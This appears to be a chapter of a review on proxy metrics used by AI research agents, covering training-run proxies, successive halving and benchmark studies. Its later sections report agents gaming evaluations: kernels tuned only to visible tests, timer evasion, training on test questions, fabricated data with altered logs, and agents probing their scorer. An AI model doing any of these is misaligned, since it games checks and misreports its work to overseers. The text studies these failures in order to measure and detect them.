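| Fresh sample | Training a Sokoban player | 17 of 23 |
| Fresh sample | Fine-tuning an image generator | 17 of 28 |
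| Fresh sample | Pruning a language model | 27 of 28 |
| No proxy named | Preference optimization | 22 of 29 |
| No proxy named | Machine unlearning | 24 of 28 |

The two tasks whose proxy uses a different benchmark or quantity have a combined success rate of 32%, compared with 45% for the three subsample tasks and 77% for the fresh-sample tasks. This gap is weak evidence against cross-benchmark proxies, because the tasks with no named proxy had the highest success rate, at 81%. Success rates also vary far more among the subsample tasks, from 7% to 100%, than the averages vary between proxy types.

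The tasks differ in headroom, the amount of improvement that a realistic change could bring. For the image classifiers, the baseline is a plain average of 72 models, and better ways to combine them are easy to find. Seventeen of the 28 submissions have the same rounded final accuracy, 69.4%, which suggests that many agents found similar improvements. For pruning, the baseline removes most of a model's weights and does no training afterwards. One agent added training to repair the damage and reduced the perplexity from 53.4 to about 13. With this much headroom, an agent could beat either baseline using a mediocre proxy.

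The math task has much less room for improvement. The baseline already uses a strong training method, and the best submission raised its accuracy only from 43.6% to 44.9%. Even a perfect proxy can't help an agent make an improvement it doesn't know how to make. Chi and colleagues convert all results to a common scale, but the problem remains because the scale measures progress towards a perfect score, which on the math task would require a small model to answer every question in a difficult competition correctly.

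Noise matters more when the possible gains are small. The final math score comes from 1,920 answers, so randomness in the answers could give it a standard error of up to 1.1 points. The five successful submissions beat the baseline by 0.1 to 1.3 points, and none of these gains is clearly real. The 20 unsuccessful submissions are also weaker evidence of failure than they seem, because they were all compared with the same baseline run. The median submission scored 42.9%, 0.7 points below the baseline, and that gap could exist because the baseline run scored slightly high by chance.

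The low success rate on the math task could therefore mean either that the proxy is useless or that the proxy is good but the task is hard. The molecule task is no easier to interpret, because agents could use the likelihood of validation molecules instead of the official proxy.

Whether the original method involves training predicts success better than the type of proxy does. The original methods for averaging classifiers and for pruning involve no training, so an agent can run them in full during its four hours. On these two tasks, 55 of 56 scored submissions beat the baseline, compared with 106 of 215 on the other eight. The two tasks also leave plenty of room to improve on the baseline, so this comparison can't show that short training runs caused the failures on the other eight.

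### Changing the proxy and keeping the final tests

A fairer comparison would give agents different proxies for the same task. Zhao and colleagues did this for programming with SpecBench, a benchmark of 30 tasks that range from a parser for a simple data format to an entire operating system. The agent can see a description of the whole system and tests that each cover one feature. The hidden tests combine these features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may require all three in one query.

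Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but often far fewer of the hidden ones. One database program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, because its parts did not share the information needed for a combined query. The worst gaps between the two pass rates were larger on longer tasks. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

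Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but they found that deliberate exploits were rare. The most common failure was a program whose parts worked separately but not together. Such a program did what the visible tests rewarded, but those tests covered only part of the job.

To see whether a closer match would narrow the gap, the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, first simpler ones and then some about as hard as the hidden tests. They did not change the hidden tests. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on a task to write a C compiler, and hardly changed on several others.

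A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a better program, because harder visible tests can lower the visible score without changing the hidden score. This can't explain the compiler's result, because its gap grew. Unless its visible score rose, the program must have lost at least 25 points on the hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the compiler agent struggled to satisfy a larger set of tests that made conflicting demands on closely connected code. They think richer tests help an agent that could already combine the features but had no reason to, and can backfire if combining them is too hard.

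## Short and small training runs as proxies

Using fewer test questions saves little computing time when most of that time goes into training the model. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a language model writes new reinforcement-learning algorithms, and a full test of one algorithm means training with it three times for a million steps each. That takes 4 to 10 GPU-hours, so one GPU can test two to six algorithms a day.

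To test more ideas, an agent has to train for fewer steps, on less data or with a smaller model. Agents in AI4AI-Bench often have to do this because the final run can take up to twelve hours. However, a recipe that does well in a short or small run may not be the best one in the full run.

### When the fast starter loses

Suppose an agent is comparing two training recipes, A and B. Their validation losses after t minutes, where lower is better, are

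loss of A = 3.10 + 0.50 / √t

loss of B = 3.00 + 1.10 / √t

The first number in each formula is the loss that the recipe approaches with unlimited training. The second determines how far the loss is above that level at a given time.

| Minutes of training | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.324 | 3.492 |
| 20 | 3.212 | 3.246 |
| 36 | 3.183 | 3.183 |
| 60 | 3.165 | 3.142 |
| 720 | 3.119 | 3.041 |

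A wins the five-minute test by a wide margin, but the curves cross after 36 minutes and B is clearly better after twelve hours. A might, for instance, be a smaller model that completes more training steps in five minutes but can't learn as much in the end. Repeating the short test with more validation data or more random seeds would only make the agent more confident in the wrong choice.

It also matters whether the short run is complete or cut off early. Training programs usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which brings the loss down. Karpathy's script does this over the second half by default. Five minutes into a twelve-hour run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss isn't comparable with the final loss of a five-minute run.

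*DualEvolve* (2026), a system that searches for better recommendation models, gives some idea of how often short tests pick the wrong winner. The candidate with the best full evaluation also ranked first in the short test in only 7 of 16 searches. In others it ranked between second and tenth, so a search that kept only the early leader would often have lost the eventual winner. One candidate that trailed in the short test, with a score of 0.4553, reached 0.5987 in the full evaluation. This was 0.0074 better than its search's recorded winner, although a margin this small could be noise.

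Researchers in neural architecture search, the automated design of neural networks, measured this kind of rank agreement before research agents existed. They too had far more designs than they could train in full.

### Successive halving

The standard response is to avoid relying on a single short test. Successive halving first trains many candidates briefly. It then drops the worse half, doubles the training time for the rest, and repeats until one is left. The table shows a search that starts with A, B and 14 other recipes.

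| Round | Candidates | Minutes each | Total minutes | Loss of A | Loss of B | B survives if it ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 5 | 80 | 3.324 | 3.492 | In the top 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 80 | 3.258 | 3.348 | In the top 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 3.212 | 3.246 | In the top 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 40 | 80 | 3.179 | 3.174 | First |
| 5 | 1 | 80 | 80 | | 3.123 | |

Every round takes 80 minutes of computing, or 400 in total. Training all 16 recipes for 80 minutes each would take 1,280 minutes. If the search continues each surviving run instead of restarting it, the total falls to 240 minutes, but then the learning rate can't follow a schedule that ends with each round.

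B wins here only if it survives the first three rounds. If just one other recipe is as fast as A, B comes third after 20 minutes and drops out. A longer first round would protect slow starters, but the same computing time would then cover fewer candidates. A related method, Hyperband, spreads this risk by running successive halving several times with first rounds of different lengths.

Successive halving also assumes a fixed list of candidates. A research agent writes new candidates by editing the survivors, so if the first cut favors fast starters, the agent's later candidates will probably be fast starters too.

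### Proxies that get stronger during the search

*RLDISCOVER* adapts staged testing to a search that keeps producing new candidate programs. Each program first trains for 50,000 steps with one random seed. The more promising ones train for 200,000 steps with two seeds, and the best five get the full test of a million steps with three seeds. The first stage uses a sixtieth of the full test's training steps and probably takes 4 to 10 minutes of computing time.

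A new program has only a 50,000-step score, so the system compares it with the current leader's score after 50,000 steps. This is fair, but it can still exclude slow starters if the leader started fast. As long as the second stage has room, the best new program in each round moves on even if it doesn't match the leader. This exception doesn't help a slow starter that comes second in its round.

Baskaran, Hebbar and colleagues, in *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents*, make the proxy itself change as the search goes on. They see three problems with the usual proxies:

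1. A weak proxy promotes candidates that look good early and fail later.
2. A strong proxy takes too much computing time to use on every candidate.
3. If each candidate defines its own evaluation, the scores aren't comparable.

Their solution is a layer outside the agent that tests all candidates under identical conditions. Early in the search, the tests use shorter training or less data to save compute. As the search converges, they become closer to the full run.

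Stronger tests matter most late in a search, when the candidates are more alike. If a short run predicts the full score with a typical error of one point, the correlation between the two scores is 0.95 among early candidates whose true quality has a standard deviation of three points. The correlation falls to 0.45 among late candidates with a standard deviation of half a point.

Strengthening the proxy later can't bring back a good candidate that the weak version discarded. The system also has to retest the previous best candidate whenever the proxy changes, because scores from longer and shorter runs aren't comparable.

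Baskaran and colleagues added their layer to MLEvolve, an existing search program for machine-learning agents, and tested it on a Kaggle competition from *MLE-bench* to predict pressure in a medical ventilator. A single 12-hour run reached a mean absolute error of 0.1354, which they say is better than all previous methods. This shows that the system can work, but not how much the adaptive proxy contributed. Measuring that would require running the same search several times with each of an adaptive proxy, a fixed weak one and a fixed strong one, on more than one competition.

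An alternative is to learn from experience which proxies to trust. *ArchPilot* (2025) computes several proxy scores for each candidate, adjusts their weights to fit the true scores collected so far, and uses the result to estimate the true scores of new candidates. Each true score requires a full training run, so there are few to learn from, and the weights may not suit candidates that work differently from those already scored.

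### Five-minute runs and larger models

In Karpathy's *autoresearch*, the five-minute score is a proxy only for longer or larger runs. Ferreira and colleagues compared nine search methods on his script, giving each 24 hours of training time and three repeated runs. Most methods could change only 14 settings, such as model depth, batch size and learning rates. The table gives some of the results in bits per byte. Lower is better, and the unmodified script scores about 0.991.

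| Method | What it can change | Average best score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | All the training code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | All the training code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
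| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |

TPE is a classical optimizer that estimates which settings tend to go with good scores. Centaur combines CMA-ES with a language model. On 30% of trials, the language model receives the optimizer's internal state and can replace the optimizer's proposal.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that an agent editing the code falls short of the best classical methods, even with Opus 4.6. But the agent's average is 0.0002 worse than TPE's, about a tenth of the standard error of that difference, so the two are effectively tied. Centaur's lead over TPE is more convincing, at about twice its standard error, but it still rests on three runs of each method.

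Some of the differences have little to do with training recipe quality. Random search lost 56% of its trials to out-of-memory errors, compared with 11% for TPE. Avoiding crashes leaves a method more time for useful trials, but it doesn't make the successful recipes better suited to long training.

The comparison covers only five-minute runs, so it can't show which method's recipe would perform best after several hours. The best batch size, model depth and learning rate can depend on how long training lasts, so both classical optimizers and agents may choose values in five-minute runs that are wrong for a longer one.

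Karpathy has reported one check of whether improvements found on a small model carry over to a larger one. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), an agent spent about two days improving a 12-layer version of nanochat, his small language model. It tried roughly 700 changes, about one every four minutes, and found about 20 that lowered the validation loss. Karpathy then applied these changes to a 24-layer model. The time needed to train to the level of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, about 11%. Blockchain News' *Karpathy’s Autoresearch Boosts Nanochat Training* (2026) gives the same figures and attributes them to a Twitter post by Karpathy.

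This is encouraging because the proxy differed from the final metric in both model size and the quantity measured. But the result is for all 20 changes together, so fifteen of them might have helped the larger model while the other five slowed it down. It also doesn't show whether any of the roughly 680 rejected changes would have worked better at 24 layers. To measure that, Karpathy would also have to train the larger model with a sample of the rejected changes.

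### Getting more information from a small model

A small or half-trained model may fail nearly every question on a hard benchmark, so its accuracy doesn't help an agent choose between candidates. Cross-entropy loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, varies more smoothly but may be only weakly related to performance on the final task.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) look for a better signal by taking a correct solution written by a stronger model and recording how highly the model being evaluated ranks each next token. A model that can't solve a problem may still rank the right next step highly. They combine ten such measurements with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 proxy metrics.

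They first used these to rank 18 language models on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. In each round, they chose or fitted a proxy using four benchmarks and a random 60% of the models, then tested its ranking of all 18 models on the other two benchmarks. The table gives the average Spearman rank correlation.

| Proxy | Correlation with benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|
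| Cross-entropy loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| One of the 80 metrics | 0.54 |
| A combination of three metrics | 0.78 |
| A linear ranker that uses all 80 metrics | 0.81 |

If the scores are roughly normal, a proxy with a correlation of 0.81 orders about 81% of model pairs correctly, compared with 62% for a correlation of 0.36. Much of the improvement comes from fitting a combination of metrics to known results, since a single metric reaches only 0.54. The proxy is therefore less useful for a new kind of task that has no results to fit.

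Ranking may also be easier in this experiment than it would be for a new model. The ranker has 80 weights and learns from only about 11 models, all of which appear again in the test. A model that is good at one mathematics competition is usually good at another, so the ranker might partly be recognizing models that did well before. Ranking the models by their average score on the four known benchmarks would be a useful comparison.

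In a second experiment, Patel and colleagues tested small models directly as proxies, using them to predict which of 25 collections of training text would produce the best model with a billion parameters. The smallest proxy models had four million parameters, 250 times fewer. If the amount of training text shrinks in proportion, training one of these takes about 62,500 times less computing.

At roughly this scale, the best of the 80 metrics correctly ordered more than 85% of the 300 pairs of collections. A researcher using the small models' benchmark accuracy would need proxy models that take over a tenth of the full compute to do as well. The choice of what to measure on a small model can therefore matter as much as the model's size. The 85% is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked this metric after seeing how all 80 performed on the same comparison.

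Learning curves can cross, so an agent could extend each candidate's curve and compare the forecasts instead of the scores after a short run. With recipes A and B, a good fit to the first 20 minutes would show that B will overtake A. Patel and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation in their third experiment. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, a language model whose developers released its intermediate versions, and predicted its accuracy on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps.

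The typical error was 2.4 percentage points with the paper's proxies, compared with 5.9 using cross-entropy loss and 5.5 using the amount of training alone. But the proxies gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, and on one they were off by 6.9 points while the simplest method was almost exact. An error of 2 or 3 points is small for planning a large training run but too large for choosing between late candidates in an agent's search. All the forecasts come from a single model, so they don't show whether the method would rank two competing recipes correctly.

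### Testing a model before post-training

A full training run may have several stages, and a developer may have to choose between models before the last stage. Post-training turns a base model, which has mainly learned to predict text, into one that can follow instructions or work as an agent. Base models can rarely use the tools that coding agents need, so nearly all of them score close to zero on an agent benchmark.

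Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, get around this by starting the base model near the end of somebody else's work. They take a successful run by a strong coding agent and repeat the task's tests after every change to the code. The first change that makes the tests pass is the decisive step. They then give the base model everything that happened before this step and test it in three ways:

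1. They measure how probable the model finds the decisive change.
2. They ask it to pick that change from four options, where the other three fail the tests.
3. They let it write its own continuation, up to 32 times, and check whether any attempt passes.

They compared these results for ten base models with the corresponding post-trained models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The decisive steps came from a separate benchmark, DeepSWE.

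| Test of the base model | Spearman correlation with the score after post-training |
|---|---|
| Probability of the decisive change | 0.964 |
| Up to 32 attempts to continue | 0.951 |
| Choice among four changes | 0.867 |
| RepoBench XFirst (completing code across files) | 0.830 |
| MBPP (writing short programs) | 0.091 |
| HumanEval (writing short functions) | −0.394 |

A correlation of 0.964 among ten models is what two rankings would have if they differed only by three swaps of neighboring models. With so few models, HumanEval's negative correlation could easily have occurred by chance, so it doesn't show that worse scores are a good sign. The sample is also too small to show that the new tests are better than RepoBench, whose correlation has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 0.96.

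More attempts don't always improve the proxy. When the researchers took the decisive steps from SWE-bench Verified itself, the correlation for the third test fell from 0.988 with 16 attempts to 0.906 with 32. At 32 attempts, the best models solved up to 84% of the tasks, so the test no longer separated them well.

Each developer used its own post-training methods, which could inflate the correlations, since a developer that builds strong base models may also be good at post-training. Yu and colleagues therefore gave three of the base models identical further training. The resulting models scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% on SWE-bench Verified. All three tests predicted this order using steps from another benchmark, though the agreement was weaker for some tests when the steps came from other sources. Any one test would predict the order correctly by chance one time in six.

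Neither study shows what happens when an agent optimizes the proxy, because the developers of the 18 models and the ten base models weren't trying to raise these particular scores. An agent trying to raise them could train its model on many solutions in the style of the expert texts, which might make the next token easier to predict without helping the model solve a new problem. In Smith's DNA experiment, the proxy was useful for most programs written without feedback but failed for those that agents had pushed to the highest scores. To test for the same failure here, researchers would have to let an agent optimize one of these proxies and then put both its chosen model and some rejected ones through the full training.

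## Cases in which agents exploited the visible score

An agent can raise its visible score by writing a program that works well only under the test conditions the agent can see. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, documents this in GPU kernels. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 tried to speed up kernels for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. Nobody told the models to game the benchmark, but 16 of their 53 apparent wins failed on a configuration they could not test.

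### Kernels that suit only the visible tests

Each search lasted 10 to 15 rounds. In every round, the model proposed a new version of the kernel, and the system kept it if it had a higher visible score than the current version. This score combined the kernel's speed on three configurations, such as three grid sizes, and fell to zero if any answer was wrong. After the search, Gallego scored the final kernel once on a held-out configuration with a new size, a new parameter or a different kind of data. The instructions required a kernel that worked for any configuration.

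A kernel counted as a win if it was at least 5% faster than the starting kernel on the visible score. On the held-out configuration, ten of the 16 failures were slower than the starting kernel, four ran at about the same speed and two gave wrong answers.

Opus 4.7 produced a typical failure on a cryptographic task. Every visible configuration used polynomials of degree 2, so the model wrote a fast path for that degree and left a slow general path for the rest. Its kernel was 8.1 times as fast as the original on the visible configurations, but 10% slower on the held-out one, which used degree 3. The instructions banned hard-coding such values, but the kernel did not break this rule because it read the degree at run time and then chose a path.

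Gallego sorts the failures into four modes and keeps them apart from benign cases.

| Grade | What goes wrong | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A | The kernel is fast on the visible configurations, and correct but slow on others | 9 |
| B | Code that the visible tests never run gives wrong answers | 2 |
| C | The instructions reveal the held-out configuration, and the kernel has special code for it | 4, all counted as successes |
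| D | The method suits the visible sizes or data but not others | 3 |
| Benign | The held-out configuration leaves no room for improvement | 2 |

Gallego treats grades A and B as gaming and grade D as ordinary overfitting. In one grade D case, Gemini's method was 6.9 times as fast on evenly spread data but lost almost all of that gain on data concentrated in a few values. In one benign case, the starting kernel already ran at 97% of the hardware's limit on the held-out grid, so no kernel could have been much faster.

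By these grades, 11 of the 53 wins (21%) came from gaming. Including the four grade C cases, whose kernels passed the held-out test, would raise the share to 28%.

"Gaming" describes what the code does, and the model may not have intended it. A wrong constant in code that no visible test runs looks like an ordinary bug. In the grade A case with the second-largest loss, Opus 4.7 rewrote a routine that the held-out configuration uses far more heavily, and the kernel ran at a third of its original speed on that configuration. The held-out configuration never appeared in the model's reasoning in ten rounds.

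The grades are also uncertain. Claude Fable 5 assigned them, and a second language model then graded 21 cases without seeing Claude's grades. The two models' grades matched in 15 of them. By the second model's grades, the 16 failures would be nine cases of gaming, three of overfitting and four benign cases.

The overall failure rate of 30% has a 95% interval of about 20% to 44%, even if the wins are independent. Gallego ran each model once per task on one type of chip. When he repeated three of the searches, the degree-2 task failed again by almost the same amount, but through a different shortcut. Another failure didn't recur, because the model didn't find the original speed-up.

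### Held-out tests that an agent can guess

The grade C cases arose because Gallego had accidentally named the held-out configuration in the instructions for three tasks. He reran these tasks with all three models, with and without the disclosure. Removing the disclosure eliminated the special code it had prompted in all four affected kernels. But eight of nine kernels passed the held-out test without the disclosure and seven of nine passed with it, so the leak didn't generally determine which kernels passed. It clearly mattered in one case, where GPT-5.5's kernel ran at 2.31 times the original speed with the disclosure and 0.68 times without it.

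Hiding the configuration doesn't help if a model can guess it. In one of the reruns, GPT-5.5 wrote code for the hidden setting because that setting is part of a public standard. This was harmless because the model tuned every setting equally well. In two other tasks, the models had prepared for power-of-two sizes, so testing on other, held-out sizes exposed overly specialized kernels.

The final metric also has to measure speed. A test that checked only for correct answers would have passed all nine grade A kernels.

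More visible configurations would help, but a useful guarantee requires many. Gallego calculates how many with the same kind of counting argument as the proof for the Ladder. If the agent learns only whether each of ten proposals is an improvement, keeping the error within a tenth of the score's range with 95% confidence takes about 530 configurations. With the detailed feedback the models actually received, it takes about 67,000.

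### Faults in the measurement itself

Some agents exploited the way the evaluator measured speed. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents sometimes reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 times because their kernels returned a stored answer instead of repeating the calculation. Agents in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) also moved work to places the timer didn't cover, or delayed it until the timer had stopped. If the operators use the same timer for the final metric, these kernels will appear just as fast there.

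In response, *SOL-ExecBench* changed its evaluator, which now varies the inputs and clears stored data before each timed run. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* instead relies on rules against cheating in every agent's instructions. Rules alone may be too weak, since the degree-2 kernel complied with the wording of a rule but defeated its purpose.

### Training on the test questions

In an extended evaluation of *PostTrainBench*, where agents may test on the final questions but not train on them, the language-model judge raised 23 flags for forbidden data, spread over five agents. Rank and colleagues describe four kinds of violation:

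1. Agents trained directly on the test questions.
2. They copied test questions into data that they labeled as synthetic.
3. They wrote new training data to match particular questions that the model had failed, or the test's grading criteria.
4. They used another data set that contained material derived from the test.

The judge also caught one agent, Kimi K2.5, submitting a published instruction-tuned model after its own training attempts had failed.

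Some violations are hard to distinguish from honest work. Researchers often look at a model's errors on validation data and add training examples of the same kind. This can count as cheating when the visible questions also decide the final result. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the test questions of a function-calling benchmark, possibly by mistake, since they were published under the label "train".

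Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 flags in 84 runs, or 14%. Eight of the flags were on HumanEval, the programming benchmark, which accounted for only 12 of the runs. If each flag belongs to a different run, the judge flagged two-thirds of the HumanEval runs and 6% of the others, so the overall rate is a poor estimate of the rate on any single benchmark.

Flagged runs get the untrained model's score, which may partly explain why Opus 4.6, the best agent overall, averaged only 24.7% on HumanEval, compared with 40.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rank and colleagues see a link between an agent's ability and its tendency to break rules, but the evidence is weak because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall and had no flagged runs. They also warn that their judge may miss violations or flag honest runs.

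### Results from made-up data

*DeltaML-Bench* checks both the code and the evidence that training took place. Automatic checks look for scores written directly into the program, missing model files and losses that don't fall. A language model also reads the log of the whole run. A serious violation invalidates the result.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 had to improve a model that predicts a property of molecules. After more than four hours of software errors and training runs that took too long, it could not even load the main machine-learning library. It then invented a data set, altered its training records to satisfy the automatic checks and reported an error 59% below the baseline. The checks had in effect become a second visible score for the agent to raise, but the run failed the audit of its log.

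The table gives the share of runs that the audit flagged. Modular is a standard agent program, and ARG is a search program built by the benchmark's designers.

| Agent | 6-hour runs flagged (%) | 12-hour runs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 with Modular | 33.3 | 47.9 |
| GPT-5 with Modular | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| Either model with ARG | 0 | 0 |

The paper doesn't compare scores with and without the checks, so their effect on the benchmark's overall results is unclear. They may have had a large effect on an industrial defect detection task. All four six-hour runs by Claude Sonnet 4 with Modular count as beating the baseline, but the audit flagged all four, and their average score is zero. The benchmark's success rates seem to include some flagged runs, so the average scores are a safer basis for comparing agents.

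ARG's clean record covers 576 runs, so luck can't explain it. But the designers didn't test which part of ARG was responsible, and they don't know how often their audit is wrong. They also report that 89% of flagged runs had repeated technical failures. Without the same figure for honest runs, this doesn't show that failures lead agents to cheat.

### Solvers outside the feedback loop

An agent that builds a benchmark can also exploit its score. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had the language model Muse Spark 1.1 write sets of ten research tasks and revise them over ten rounds. The model's aim was to make the tasks hard, so it did better when the solvers, the models attempting the tasks, scored lower. The solvers in the feedback loop were Muse Spark itself and a smaller model, Muse Glimmer.

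The agent can easily get low scores without writing a good benchmark, either by writing tasks that nobody could solve or by writing tasks that are hard only for the two solvers used for scoring. To catch broken tasks, the researchers run a reference solution and have a language model review the benchmark's quality. To catch tasks aimed at particular solvers, they add two outside solvers whose results the agent never sees. Nemotron, a model from NVIDIA, attempts the tasks after every round, and Claude Opus 5 attempts only the best version.

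The table compares two benchmarks on judging replies to peer reviews, one that the agent built alone and one built with detailed human direction. Lower scores mean harder tasks.

| Solver | Place in the search | Agent alone | With detailed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | In the loop | 90 | 43.5 |
| Muse Glimmer | In the loop | 84 | 51.2 |
| Nemotron | Outside | 80 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Outside | 98.0 | 65.9 |

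The directed benchmark was much harder for the outside solvers as well, so the agent had not simply found weaknesses of the two models in the loop. This check is rough, because each solver tried each of the ten tasks only once. It also can't expose a faulty grading rule, because such a rule would lower every solver's score. The reviewing model is supposed to catch faulty rules, but Muse Spark is also the reviewer and may overlook its own mistakes.

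### How the treatment of cheating changes a result

An evaluator who detects cheating still has to decide how to score it. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, faced this choice in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

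According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's usual rule gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, and the most generous rule gives over 270 hours. R&D World reports a third estimate that excludes the runs with cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
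| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though all three estimates come from the same model and the same runs. Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes much of the evidence about long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. The test tasks take people at most about a day, so the 270-hour estimate is also far beyond anything METR measured. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust.

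METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that OpenAI's agents had attacked an outside system mainly to learn how their scorer worked. Keeping the final evaluation out of an agent's workspace may therefore not be enough to seal it.

### Why case reports do not give a rate

A report of a 1,000-fold speed-up proves that an exploit happened, but it doesn't show how many other runs were legitimate or how many exploits went unnoticed. Researchers are also more likely to notice and publish striking cases.

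The studies that count cases use different denominators. Gallego's 30% is a share of wins, the 14% for Opus 4.6 is flags per run, and the figures from *DeltaML-Bench* are shares of all runs. None of these figures can be used as a general rate of cheating by research agents.

To compare hacking rates, researchers need a fixed set of tasks and one rule for every attempt. Zhao and colleagues define the hacking rate as the percentage of tasks in which an agent improves the public score without improving the private one. This definition doesn't require guessing the agent's intent, but it also counts honest overfitting and benign failures. In Gallego's study, those make up five to seven of the 16 failures, depending on the grader.

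If researchers rely on an audit instead, they need to know how often it is wrong. When a share t of runs involve cheating, and the audit catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of honest runs,

share flagged = d × t + f × (1 − t)

The audit in *DeltaML-Bench* flagged 10.9% of GPT-5's six-hour runs with Modular. If it catches half of all cheating and never flags an honest run, the true rate is 22%. If it catches 80% and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, the true rate is 8%. The audit flagged none of the 576 runs with ARG, which suggests that false alarms are rare, provided it works equally well on both programs' logs. This result doesn't show how much cheating the audit misses.
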